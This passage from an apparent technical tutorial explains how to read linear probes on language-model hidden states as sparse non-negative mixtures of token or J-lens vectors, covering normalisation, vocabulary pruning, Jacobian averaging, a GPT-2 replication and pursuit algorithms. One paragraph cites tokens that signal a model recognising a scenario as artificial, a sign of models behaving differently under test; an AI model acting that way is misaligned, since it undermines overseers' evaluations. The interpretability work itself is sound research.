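The probe's threshold, measured in logits, therefore varies between hidden states. With a bias of −2, the weighted sum of logits must exceed 2 when $s(h)$ is 1, but only 0.5 when $s(h)$ is 4, so two texts with identical logits can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Reporting the scores $\tilde u_t \cdot h$ instead of logits avoids this problem, because the threshold for their weighted sum is always $-b$. Training the probe on normalised hidden states also works at the last layer, but only approximately at earlier layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) defines the scores at earlier layers with a divisor computed after a linear map from the hidden state to the final layer, so normalising the original state does not cancel the divisor exactly.

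Researchers often standardise each dimension of the hidden states before training a probe. If so, they have to divide each trained weight by that dimension's standard deviation before comparing $w$ with any token vector.

### Centring and scaling

A researcher who centres the token vectors should do so after pruning. They can centre the vectors before or after mapping them back to an earlier layer, because the mapping is linear.

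Scaling every vector to length one leaves the cone unchanged, but it affects which tokens a fitting procedure picks. Take a probe direction of (1, 0), a token "red" at (1, 0) and a fragment at (2, 2). The fragment has the larger dot product with the probe, 2 against 1, although "red" matches the direction exactly. After scaling, the dot products are 1 for "red" and 0.71 for the fragment. *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for passing intermediate states between language models, scales its token vectors this way. For a probe, it makes sense to scale the vectors while fitting and then divide each weight by the original length of its vector, so that the weight multiplies the token's actual score.

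### Pruning the vocabulary

Vocabularies hold many entries that no reader wants in a description: special tokens that mark the start or end of a text, fragments of words, and several spellings of the same word. Wang and colleagues exclude only the special tokens. Murphy and Brostow, who needed words that five families of models share, are much stricter. They start from the 40,000 most frequent English words and keep a word only if it

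- is lower-case, purely alphabetic and longer than three letters;
- has an entry in WordNet, a lexical database, and is not a stop word such as "the";
- forms a single token, with a leading space, in all five vocabularies.

Of the 40,000 words, 13,369 pass. The leading space matters because "red" with a space in front normally begins a word, while without the space it may come from the middle of a longer one. For one experiment, Murphy and Brostow also kept only one word per stem, which would stop "walk" and "walking" from both appearing in a short list.

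Some of these rules would damage a probe reading by removing useful tokens. The length rule removes "bad", "lie" and "not". The lower-case rule removes "France", and a typical stop-word list removes "I" and "you", which the reading of a probe for first-person writing would need. A researcher with a single model can also ignore other models' vocabularies.

Fragments are harder to judge because they sometimes stand in for words missing from the vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found "blackmail" in their readings only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". They also list 28 tokens that signal that a model recognizes a scenario as artificial. Nine are fragments, such as "hypoth" and "artific", and a dictionary of whole words would omit them. One compromise is to keep a fragment if it begins only a few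 common words, and to print those words beside it.

Near-copies are easier to handle. The researcher can keep one spelling of each word, or average the vectors of all its spellings into one entry. Either choice hides whether a probe responds to capitalisation itself. Translations raise the same issue. In one transcript, Gurnee and colleagues found both "fake" and the Chinese character for it near the top of a list. Dropping the Chinese tokens would have lost no useful information there, but it would lose a lot if the probe distinguished Chinese text from English.

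No published study appears to compare pruning rules for probes. An easy safeguard is to fit the mixture twice, once with the pruned dictionary and once with every token except the special ones. If the second fit is much better at the same $k$, the pruning has removed something that the probe responds to, and the pruned tokens that appear in the second fit will usually show what it is.

### Carrying token vectors back to the probe's layer

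A probe at layer $\ell$ scores the hidden states of layer $\ell$, whereas token vectors score those of the last layer. To bring the two together, suppose that someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$. The later layers turn it into a change of roughly $K\delta$ in the final hidden state at position $p'$, where $K$ is the *Jacobian*, a square matrix of partial derivatives:

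$$K = \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,p}}$$

The score of token $t$ then changes by

$$\tilde u_t \cdot (K\delta) = (K^\top \tilde u_t) \cdot \delta$$

so $K^\top \tilde u_t$ does at layer $\ell$ what the token vector does at the end. The matrix $K$ is different for every text and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all starting positions $p$, all positions $p'$ from $p$ onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data. Multiplying a token's row by this average Jacobian $J_\ell$ gives its *J-lens vector*:

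$$v_t = J_\ell^\top \tilde u_t$$

Because the average includes later positions, $v_t$ measures how strongly a hidden state inclines the model to produce the token now or at some later point, not only as the next word. Averaging over texts removes effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues define the vectors as rows of the unembedding matrix times $J_\ell$ and do not mention the gains at that point, although their lens does apply the normalisation. Murphy and Brostow, Wang and colleagues, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* all fold the gains into the vectors. Without them, the dot products do not reproduce the lens's ranking.

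For each text, the computation takes one backward pass per dimension of the hidden state. That is 4,608 passes for the Gemma-2 model from the first section, though a computer can run many at once. A researcher needs to do the computation only once per model. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten texts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the methods it was compared with, and adding more improved it modestly. Murphy and Brostow used 256 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The *jacobian lens* folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains lenses that its maintainers fitted on 100 WikiText passages. A later section covers how much a lens depends on its fitting text.

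By default, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the second-to-last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the lists. They also tried holding attention patterns fixed, counting only the current position, and counting only later positions, and report that their qualitative results held up.

The raw logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. At a single position, the final hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add to it, so

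$$K = I + \frac{\partial(\text{later additions})}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Using raw token vectors at layer $\ell$ keeps the identity term and ignores the second term and all effects on later positions. This loses little near the end of the model, where few additions remain.

Carrying the vectors back also answers the objection from the first section that a model could rotate its hidden states at each layer and make the logit lens useless. Murphy and Brostow consider a model that multiplies the states of layer $\ell$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and undoes the change in later layers. Each J-lens vector $v_t$ then becomes $M^{-\top} v_t$. A probe direction has to change in the same way, so an exact mixture of J-lens vectors keeps its weights, while an exact mixture of raw token vectors generally does not, because the raw vectors don't change.

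For reading probes, a mixture is better founded than a ranking by dot product, because the weights of an exact mixture do not depend on the coordinates used for the hidden state, while the dot product of a J-lens vector with a probe direction does. Ranking suits steering vectors, which are displacements of the hidden state, because their dot products with J-lens vectors are independent of coordinates. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions in both ways, as a sparse non-negative combination of J-lens vectors and as a list of the tokens with the highest and lowest dot products.

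Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* of a layer as the set of sparse non-negative combinations of $k$ J-lens vectors, where $k$ is usually at most 25. This set is a union of cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens, rather than a single subspace. Murphy and Brostow use the same term for the whole arrangement of J-lens vectors, with no limit on $k$. Gurnee and colleagues apply the decomposition to hidden states, steering vectors and the feature directions of sparse autoencoders, but not to trained probes, although the calculation would be the same.

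### Which layers give readable lists

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third, the top J-lens tokens were mostly noise. They became coherent at about layer 38 and remained so until about layer 92, after which the lists just showed the word the model was about to produce. The boundaries will differ in other models, and in some the change is more gradual. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter with its own fitted lens, also reports noise in about the first third of the layers.

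Raw token vectors, which the logit lens uses, become readable at later layers than J-lens vectors. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before giving its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" at the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah". Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine between a token's J-lens vector and its raw vector rises from near zero to about 0.7, and it approaches one in the last few layers. On each of six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered the concept more reliably than the logit lens, although the margin was modest on two of them.

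In the early layers, the J-lens vectors also lie in a small part of the space. A mixture can't match a probe direction outside that part, so a poor fit for an early-layer probe may not reflect what the probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether these layers hold no verbal content or the lens fails to detect it.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues could provide a third dictionary, since its trained linear map can also carry token vectors back to the layer, but it adds little here. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, Gurnee and colleagues found a cosine of around 0.9 between tuned-lens and raw vectors, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in prediction came from its learned bias, which does not affect the vectors' directions. In later layers, it tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, as one would expect from a lens trained to match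 the model's output.

All of this evidence concerns hidden states. Murphy and Brostow give an indirect reason to expect J-lens vectors to hold real structure. They compared the angles between word vectors across 23 language models from five families, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and matching ones score 1. Agreement between models from different families was 0.64 with raw token vectors. With J-lens vectors, it rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. This suggests that the late J-lens vectors are less particular to one model's training, but it doesn't show that they describe probes better.

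For now, it is reasonable to use J-lens vectors for a probe in the middle layers and to fit raw vectors as a comparison. The two should agree in the last few layers, and the raw vectors are simpler. For a probe in the first third of the layers, training a second probe on the same data at a later layer is probably more useful than any choice of dictionary.

### Which directions survive the averaging

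The average Jacobian $J_\ell$ can differ greatly from the Jacobians of individual texts. Suppose a model has two dimensions and its Jacobian is diagonal, with diagonal entries (1, 2) in one text and (1, −2) in another. The average has diagonal entries (1, 0). In each text, a change along the second dimension has twice the effect of a change along the first, but the two texts' effects have opposite signs and cancel in $J_\ell$. Every J-lens vector then has a zero in its second entry, so a probe that points along the second dimension gets an empty list.

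Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out in general which directions disappear. For any direction $x$ of length one, they show that

$$\lVert J_\ell\, x \rVert = a(x)\,\rho_\tau(x)\,\rho_c(x)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect that a small change along $x$ has on the final layer. The second, *lag coherence*, is the share of that effect left after averaging over later positions in one text. The third, *context coherence*, is the share of the remainder left after averaging over texts. A direction's effect remains large after both averages if it starts large, changes little from one token to the next, and is similar in different texts. The topic of a document probably has high lag coherence, while the type of the current word changes too quickly to have it.

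The surviving directions then mix to form the token vectors. If $x_i$ are the input directions of $J_\ell$ (its right singular vectors), $\sigma_i$ their strengths and $y_i$ the matching output directions, then

$$v_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(y_i \cdot \tilde u_t)\,x_i$$

No token can restore a direction whose $\sigma_i$ is zero, whatever the token's own vector is. If only a few $\sigma_i$ are large, all the token vectors lie mostly in a few dimensions, which is consistent with what Gurnee and colleagues saw in the early layers. The formula doesn't include how much the hidden states vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with nonzero $\sigma_i$ may account for almost all of that variation or almost none.

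Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on an idealised predictor and on small two-layer transformers, using artificial sequences in which they could adjust each factor separately. The strength of the directions in the lens mostly followed the predicted order. For lag coherence, it did so in every training run at one layer and in all but one at the other. The fit was looser for context coherence, where the transformers treated a feature that should have depended entirely on context much more consistently than the theory predicted. In four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the team showed only that the average Jacobian looks unlike the individual ones, so the prediction about which directions survive remains untested at that scale.

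A probe for grammar, such as one for "an adjective comes next", might be accurate and still have no good J-lens reading. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked the model to predict the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the top J-lens tokens. It did appear there when they asked the model to name the part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that favour quickly changing information, which might help with grammar probes, but they have tried these lenses only on the artificial sequences.

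### The GPT-2 replication

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. Across 60 held-out prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of the 23 tested in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places further on, a task closer to its purpose. The first J-lens was fitted on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 changed little.

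Programming errors are an unlikely explanation. Setting the Jacobian to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effect of small changes to the real network to within about one part in a million.

The first measurement agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. They regard this as harmless because they want the J-lens to find intermediate concepts. The replication did not test for those, but *The Jacobian lens* did, using the original paper's six sets of prompts. Its fitted lens beat the logit lens on all six, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on prompts with typing errors, for example. The failure to predict later tokens is harder to dismiss, and suggests that the J-lens may be a poor choice for small, older models on which the logit lens already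 works well.

The replication is more useful for exposing two false leads, the first of which was token frequency. For each token, both lenses add the same fixed bias to the score, and this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, so this must be the $u_t \cdot \beta$ term in the folding formula. Removing it worsened the logit lens's typical rank for the correct token at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, most of the way down the vocabulary. Much of the apparent accuracy at that layer had come from favouring common tokens, though the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

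The second false lead was a sparse version of the Jacobian that kept only the largest 1% of its entries. Across all 60 prompts, it had only nine distinct top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. It still seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens that always predicts them can get a good rank without using the text. The remaining entries came from two dimensions in which GPT-2's hidden states are known to take extreme values.

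The same faults could produce a token list for a probe, and they are easy to check for. One test is to fit ten-token mixtures to ten unrelated probes, plus a few trained on shuffled labels, and count the distinct tokens. The lists for the ten unrelated probes could contain up to 100. If they contain only a dozen, the choice of tokens depends mostly on the dictionary rather than the probes. Comparing the frequency of the chosen tokens with that of the whole dictionary shows whether the fit favours common words. To check for extreme dimensions, the researcher can find the few dimensions where hidden states are largest, set them to zero in the probe and in every token vector, and refit. If the list changes completely, it depended on those dimensions. Another precaution, for J-lens vectors, is to leave the first 16 or 32 positions of each text out of the average, which improved the GPT-2 lens's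 early-layer ranks up to twentyfold.

| Choice | Reason | Sign of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the gains, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction, into each token vector | The model applies them before it scores any token | Folded scores at the last layer do not reproduce the model's logits |
| Leave out each token's constant | It does not depend on the hidden state and favours common tokens | Commas and words like "the" lead the lists of unrelated probes |
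| Report token scores, or train on normalised states at the last layer | The threshold in logits moves with the size of the hidden state | Texts with equal logits get different answers |
| Prune first, then centre on the remaining tokens | The average must match the dictionary in use | The centred vectors do not sum to zero |
| Scale vectors to length one for fitting, then convert the weights back | Long vectors otherwise win places they don't deserve | The chosen tokens have unusually long vectors and low cosines with the probe |
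| Drop special tokens and keep one spelling per word | Near-copies use up a short list | The full vocabulary fits much better at the same $k$ |
| Keep fragments that point to a few common words | Many words have no token of their own | Readings miss concepts with long names |
| Use J-lens vectors in the middle layers and raw ones near the end | Later layers change what a direction does | The two dictionaries disagree in the last few layers |
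| Leave the first positions out of the average Jacobian | They can distort it | Lists change sharply when the researcher skips 16 positions |
| Fit several unrelated and shuffled probes | A faulty dictionary gives every probe similar words | Ten lists share a handful of tokens |

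## Computing the mixture

A researcher who wants to know what an existing probe detects can search for the token mixture closest to its direction. A researcher who wants to know how well a list of words can detect the property can train a new probe constrained to be a token mixture, which requires only the labelled texts. The new probe may be just as accurate as the existing one and still disagree with it about particular texts.

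One small example illustrates most of the algorithms. The probe direction is $w = (0.9, 0.6, 0.2)$, and the dictionary has three token vectors of length one: A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1).

### Non-negative least squares and the lasso

*Non-negative least squares* finds the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12 \Big\lVert w - \sum_t a_t u_t \Big\rVert^2, \qquad a_t \ge 0$$

The simplest algorithm for it is projected gradient descent, which *Fluid Antenna Channel Reconstruction with Non-Negative Least Square Detector* (2026) uses to estimate the angles from which radio signals arrive:

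1. Set every weight to zero.
2. Compute the residual, $r = w - \sum_t a_t u_t$.
3. Add $\eta\,(u_t \cdot r)$ to each weight, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Replace any negative weight with zero and return to step 2.

At the solution, every token with a positive weight has a dot product of zero with the residual, and every other token has one of zero or less. The algorithm stops when the weights meet these conditions closely enough. In the example, it finds weights of 0.45 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.2 for C, which reproduce the probe exactly.

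On a real vocabulary, the list may contain thousands of tokens. One remedy is to delete every weight below a threshold. In simulations by Slawski and Hein, this recovered the true components better than a thresholded lasso did, particularly when the true weights were small. In some of those simulations, matching pursuit and the lasso without a threshold failed every time. Thresholding is less suited to token dictionaries, because the method relies on non-negativity to regularize the weights, which doesn't work for centred vectors. It can also delete a whole concept if the concept's weight is split among ten spellings of one word.

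The *non-negative lasso* shortens the list by adding a penalty, $\lambda \sum_t a_t$, to the objective. This changes only step 3, where the amount added to each weight becomes $\eta\,(u_t \cdot r - \lambda)$. The list is empty if $\lambda$ exceeds the largest $u_t \cdot w$, and tokens enter it as $\lambda$ falls. In the example, B enters at $\lambda = 1.02$, A at 0.72 and C at 0.2.

The penalty also distorts the weights that remain. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the lasso gives B a weight of 0.44 and A a weight of 0.14, so B seems to matter about three times as much as A. Non-negative least squares on those two tokens alone gives 0.75 and 0.45. A researcher should therefore use the lasso to choose the tokens and then refit their weights without the penalty.

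### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds the list one token at a time. In its non-negative form, for which *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) gives compact pseudocode, the steps are:

1. Start with an empty list and set the residual to $w$.
2. Add the token with the largest dot product with the residual. Stop if no dot product is positive.
3. Refit the weights of all tokens on the list by non-negative least squares.
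4. Recompute the residual and return to step 2, until the list has $k$ tokens.

| Step | Dot products with the residual | Token added | Refitted weights | Cosine with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.90, B 1.02, C 0.20 | B | B 1.02 | 0.927 |
| 2 | A 0.29, B 0, C 0.20 | A | B 0.75, A 0.45 | 0.983 |
| 3 | A 0, B 0, C 0.20 | C | B 0.75, A 0.45, C 0.20 | 1 |

Adding A to the mixture lowers the weight of B from 1.02 to 0.75, because the two overlap and B had been accounting for part of A's contribution. The list rarely includes many near-copies of the same token, because once "red" is on it, for example, little of the residual points towards "Red".

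In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) applied these steps to hidden states, using J-lens vectors as the dictionary. They stopped at 16 tokens when training probes on the decomposed states and at 10 when deleting the decomposed part from the model. The steps are the same for a probe direction.

Decomposing a single probe takes little computation. With Gemma-2's 256,000 tokens and 4,608 dimensions, step 2 takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, and step 3 involves only the few tokens on the list. Speed matters more when decomposing millions of hidden states. Voulgaris and Davies (2020), in *Accelerated Search for Non-Negative Greedy Sparse Decomposition via Dimensionality Reduction*, start from a fast version of the refit and also speed up the search in step 2. They applied their method to identifying substances from light spectra.

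Pursuit doesn't always find the best list of a given length, and checking every list is impossible because 256,000 tokens allow more than $10^{47}$ lists of ten. Suppose a probe detects red triangles and has the direction (1, 1, 0). The vocabulary contains "red" at (1, 0, 0), "triangle" at (0, 1, 0) and "yield" at (0.7, 0.7, 0.14), since American yield signs are red triangles. Pursuit picks "yield" first because its dot product with the probe is 1.4, against 1 for the others. The two-token mixture is then 1.37 times "yield" plus 0.04 times "red", which captures 98% of the probe's squared length. A reader would conclude that the probe is about yielding, although "red" plus "triangle" matches it exactly.

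If pursuit continues to a third token, it adds "triangle", and the refit reduces the weight of "yield" to zero. Selecting more than $k$ tokens and then removing those with the smallest weights can therefore correct an early mistake. *Subspace pursuit* does this in every round. It adds several tokens at once, fits them together with the current list, keeps the tokens with the $k$ largest weights and refits. *The kernel of graph indices for vector search* (2025) adapts subspace pursuit to non-negative weights by changing only the least-squares step. In the example, this version recovers "red" and "triangle" with $k = 2$. In a real vocabulary, the tokens added in one round may all be spellings of one word, so the method needs a dictionary without near-copies.

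### Gradient pursuit

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes its J-space decompositions by *gradient pursuit*, which chooses tokens as matching pursuit does but replaces the full refit with a single step. In the standard form, for a list $S$, it computes

$$g_t = u_t \cdot r \ \text{ for } t \in S, \qquad c = \sum_{t \in S} g_t u_t, \qquad a_t \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; a_t + \frac{\sum_s g_s^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\, g_t\Big)$$

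The fraction is the step length that would reduce the error most in that direction if no weight had to stay above zero.

In the three-token example, the first step again gives B a weight of 1.02. Adding A leaves B's weight at 1.02, because B has a dot product of zero with the residual, and gives A only 0.29. After C is added, the weights are 0.85 for B, 0.29 for A and 0.2 for C, against 0.75, 0.45 and 0.2 for the exact answer. The mixture captures 98.6% of the squared length, but it makes B look nearly three times as important as A when the true ratio is under two. The different residual can also change which token is chosen later. Gradient pursuit saves enough compute to be worthwhile for large numbers of hidden states. For one probe, a full refit at every step takes little compute, and anyone who uses gradient pursuit should at least refit the weights for the final list of tokens.

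### Matching scores instead of weights

All the methods so far try to match the numbers in $w$. A user of the probe cares about its scores, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose that the hidden states in the example have variances of 1, 1 and 25 in the three dimensions, with no correlation. The variance of the probe's score is then

$$0.9^2 \times 1 + 0.6^2 \times 1 + 0.2^2 \times 25 = 0.81 + 0.36 + 1 = 2.17$$

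The third dimension has the smallest entry in $w$ but accounts for 46% of the variance of the score. The mixture of A and B omits that dimension, so it explains only 1.17 of 2.17, or 54%, of the variance, even though its cosine with the probe is 0.983. Trained probes are likely to have this pattern, because a small weight is enough to move the score in dimensions where hidden states vary widely.

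The remedy is to minimise the average squared difference between the two scores. Let $m$ be the mixture, $r = w - m$ the residual and $c$ a new bias for the mixture. The quantity to minimise is

$$E\big[(w \cdot h + b - m \cdot h - c)^2\big] = E\big[(r \cdot h + b - c)^2\big]$$

For any mixture, the best $c$ is $b + r \cdot \bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state, because it makes the average difference zero. What remains is the variance of $r \cdot h$, so the objective becomes

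$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; (w - m)^\top \Sigma\, (w - m), \qquad m = \sum_t a_t u_t$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Factoring it as $\Sigma = L L^\top$ turns this back into ordinary least squares:

$$(w - m)^\top \Sigma\,(w - m) = \Big\lVert L^\top w - \sum_t a_t\, L^\top u_t \Big\rVert^2$$

The researcher multiplies the probe and every token vector by $L^\top$, rescales the new token vectors to length one, and runs any of the algorithms above. The dot product of $L^\top u_t$ with $L^\top w$ is the covariance between the token's score and the probe's score, so after the rescaling, pursuit begins with the token whose score has the highest correlation with the probe's.

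In the example, $L^\top$ multiplies the third entry by five. The probe becomes (0.9, 0.6, 1) and C becomes (0, 0, 5), or (0, 0, 1) after rescaling. The dot products are 0.9 for A, 1.02 for B and 1 for C, so pursuit still begins with B. It then adds C, because the remainder of the probe has a dot product of 1 with C and only 0.29 with A.

| Tokens | Cosine with the probe | Score variance explained |
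|---|---|---|
| B | 0.927 | 48% |
| A and B (unweighted fit) | 0.983 | 54% |
| B and C (weighted fit) | 0.945 | 94% |
| A, B and C | 1 | 100% |

Adding A to B raises the cosine noticeably but hardly improves the match between scores. Selecting tokens by cosine would leave out nearly half of what changes the probe's score.

The weighted fit also doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the hidden states, unlike the closest mixture in the section on non-negative weights. The change of coordinates from the previous section multiplies $w$ and the J-lens vectors by $M^{-\top}$ and turns $\Sigma$ into $M \Sigma M^\top$. The factors of $M$ cancel, so the objective and its best mixture stay the same.

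The new difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$, which has about 10.6 million distinct entries for a model with 4,608 dimensions. If the sample has fewer hidden states than dimensions, some directions show no variance, and the fit ignores error along them. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\varepsilon I$, to $\Sigma$ prevents this by adding $\varepsilon \lVert r \rVert^2$ to the objective, which blends the weighted and unweighted fits. The few dimensions with extreme values, mentioned in the previous section, can also dominate $\Sigma$, so it is worth refitting without them.

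The hidden states should come from the kind of text the researcher wants the reading to hold for. If half of them come from each of the probe's two classes, much of the score's variance may come from the gap between the class averages. If those averages are four within-class standard deviations apart, a mixture that reproduced only the gap would explain 80% of the variance but would not explain why one positive text scores higher than another. The researcher can detect such a mixture by also computing the explained variance within each class.

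### Training the probe inside the cone

To train a token mixture directly, write $s_{it} = u_t \cdot h_i$ for the score of token $t$ on text $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones. The probe is a logistic regression with token scores as its inputs:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_t a_t s_{it} + b)}}$$

$$\min_{a \ge 0,\; b}\; -\frac1n \sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \sum_t a_t$$

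The first term is the usual logistic loss, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The problem is convex, so projected gradient descent works here too:

1. Set all weights to zero and $b$ to the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative texts.
2. Compute each text's error, $e_i = y_i - p_i$, and the vector $q = \frac1n \sum_i e_i h_i$.
3. Add $\eta\,(u_t \cdot q - \lambda)$ to each weight and $\eta$ times the average error to $b$.
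4. Replace negative weights with zero and return to step 2.

With the vector $q$, the researcher doesn't need to store every token's score on every text, which would take 2.56 billion numbers for 10,000 texts and Gemma-2's vocabulary.

On the first pass, all weights are zero and $q$ equals $\pi(1 - \pi)$ times the difference between the average positive and average negative hidden states, where $\pi$ is the share of positive texts. The first token to enter as $\lambda$ falls is therefore the one whose average score differs most between the classes. Later tokens correct the errors that remain. Because the penalty favours tokens with widely varying scores, it helps to divide each token's scores by their standard deviation before fitting and convert the weights back afterwards.

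The bias needs neither a penalty nor a sign constraint. It has to cancel the tokens' average scores, which can be far from zero. If it can't, the fit will select tokens based on their averages. Subtracting each token's average score before training avoids this and usually speeds up convergence. The bias for the original scores is then the fitted bias minus $\sum_t a_t \bar s_t$, where $\bar s_t$ is the average score of token $t$.

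As with the lasso, the penalty shrinks the weights, which makes the predicted probabilities less extreme. Refitting the selected tokens' weights without the penalty restores their scale. But if those tokens separate the training classes perfectly, the refitted weights grow without limit, so the refit should include a small penalty on the squared weights.

A decomposed probe also needs a new bias. Setting it to $b + r \cdot \bar h$ gives the same average score as the original probe. To classify well, the researcher can instead refit, on labelled texts, the bias and a single factor that multiplies all the weights.

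For a probe with a describable class on each side, the score becomes a difference between two non-negative lists:

$$\sum_t a_t^{+} s_{it} \;-\; \sum_t a_t^{-} s_{it} \;+\; b, \qquad a_t^{+},\, a_t^{-} \ge 0$$

If both lists have the same penalty, no token appears on both, because lowering its two weights equally would reduce the penalty without changing the score. Swapping the class labels only swaps the lists and reverses the sign of $b$, whereas with a single list it can change the list completely. When decomposing an existing probe, fitting $w$ and $-w$ separately approximates the entire direction twice, so if both fits were exact, their difference would be $2w$. After choosing the tokens, the researcher should fit all the weights together, keeping each token on its own side.

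A researcher can also explain an existing probe by training inside the cone with that probe's probabilities $p$ in place of the labels $y_i$. This resembles the covariance-weighted fit but gives more weight to texts near the decision threshold. For small errors, the loss weights each squared difference in score by $p(1 - p)$, so a text at 50% counts about 25 times as much as one at 99%. Training on the probabilities is therefore better than the covariance-weighted fit for understanding borderline decisions, but worse for explaining the whole range of scores.

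### Choosing the number of tokens

Pursuit produces every shorter list on the way to the longest one. As *Matrix-wise $\ell_0$-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* (2020) points out, one run therefore gives an approximate curve of fit against $k$ with no extra computation. The curve is approximate because a greedy search may miss the best list at any given length.

The researcher can choose $k$ by comparing the explained score variance on new texts, rather than the fit to the numbers in $w$, which never gets worse as $k$ grows. The researcher trains the probe on one set of texts, estimates $\Sigma$ and fits the mixtures on a second, and measures the explained score variance on a third. *A Compressed Sensing Approach to Pooled RT-PCR Testing for COVID-19 Detection* (2020) suggests a similar approach, cross-validation, for deciding how much error to accept before pursuit stops.

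The held-out curve may level off slowly and have no clear peak. A common rule is to repeat the split several times and take the smallest $k$ whose average score is within one standard error of the best. For token lists, a second curve from probes trained on shuffled labels is also useful. These probes have nothing to describe, so their curve shows how much each extra token improves the score by chance. Once another token improves the real probe's score no more than it improves theirs, further tokens add no information.

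The limit of 25 that defines the J-space comes from hidden states, and there is no special reason to use it for probes. A probe for one simple property might need three tokens. If the curve is still rising at 30, it is better to report that the list is incomplete than to keep adding tokens.

### Checking that the list is stable

The algorithms are deterministic, so repeating a fit on the same probe gives the same list. Variation comes from the probe's training data. To measure it, the researcher draws perhaps 20 random subsets of the training texts, trains a probe on each, decomposes each probe and counts how many of the resulting lists include each token. Changing only the optimiser's random seed is a much weaker check, because regularised logistic regression has a single solution that every seed should reach.

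The results in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* suggest that the first token is the most reliable. For each of 31 languages, the paper took the difference between a model's average hidden state when answering as itself and when playing a role, then decomposed this direction by gradient pursuit. The directions varied, with cosines to the English one between 0.378 and 0.911, but the first token was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11 and a similar plural noun in four more. In Chinese, it was the fragment "mitig".

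The later tokens were much less orderly. In English, "recommendations" was followed by a closing bracket with a colon, a line break, "Activities" and a Chinese character for "generation" or "substitute". In Thai, the next tokens included "(lower" and "RSA". Ranking by dot product gave different results, with "assistance" among the top ten in 21 languages. The directions are differences of means rather than trained probes, and comparing across languages is a harsher test than comparing across training subsets. Still, a reader who saw only the English list could not tell that "recommendations" recurs across languages.

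Near-synonyms cause a different kind of instability, in which a small change in the probe can replace a token with another that means nearly the same thing. If "red" is at (1, 0, 0) and "Red" is at (0.98, 0, 0.2), pursuit begins with "red" for a probe at (1, 0, 0.09) and with "Red" for a probe at (1, 0, 0.11). Counting exact token matches would make these two probes look unrelated.

Similar words can also split the weight between them. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) rebuilds token vectors of the language model Qwen 2.5, each as a weighted sum of eight other token vectors, with negative weights allowed. For the Chinese word for "reader", the eight include "readers" at 0.147 and "reader" at 0.129, but also "retail" at 0.112 and "visually" at 0.107. The relevant words are hard to tell from the irrelevant ones by their individual weights, but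 "readers" and "reader" together have 0.276, which stands out.

It therefore makes sense to group tokens whose vectors have a high cosine similarity, perhaps above 0.8, and to sum the weights and count appearances by group. Translations may need grouping by hand. Another check is to delete the leading token from the dictionary and fit again. If "excellent" replaces "great" and the fit barely changes, the reading depends on the shared meaning of the two words. If the fit gets much worse, that token itself matters, perhaps because the probe learned to detect that one word in its training texts.

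### Trading fit for coherence

Even a stable list can be hard to interpret, because pursuit chooses each word only for what it adds to the fit. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, address this with *Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (COMP), which also rewards a word for resembling those already on the list $S$. It chooses the word with the highest

$$u_t \cdot r \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} u_t \cdot u_s$$

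The refit is unchanged, and with $\kappa = 0$ the method is ordinary non-negative matching pursuit.
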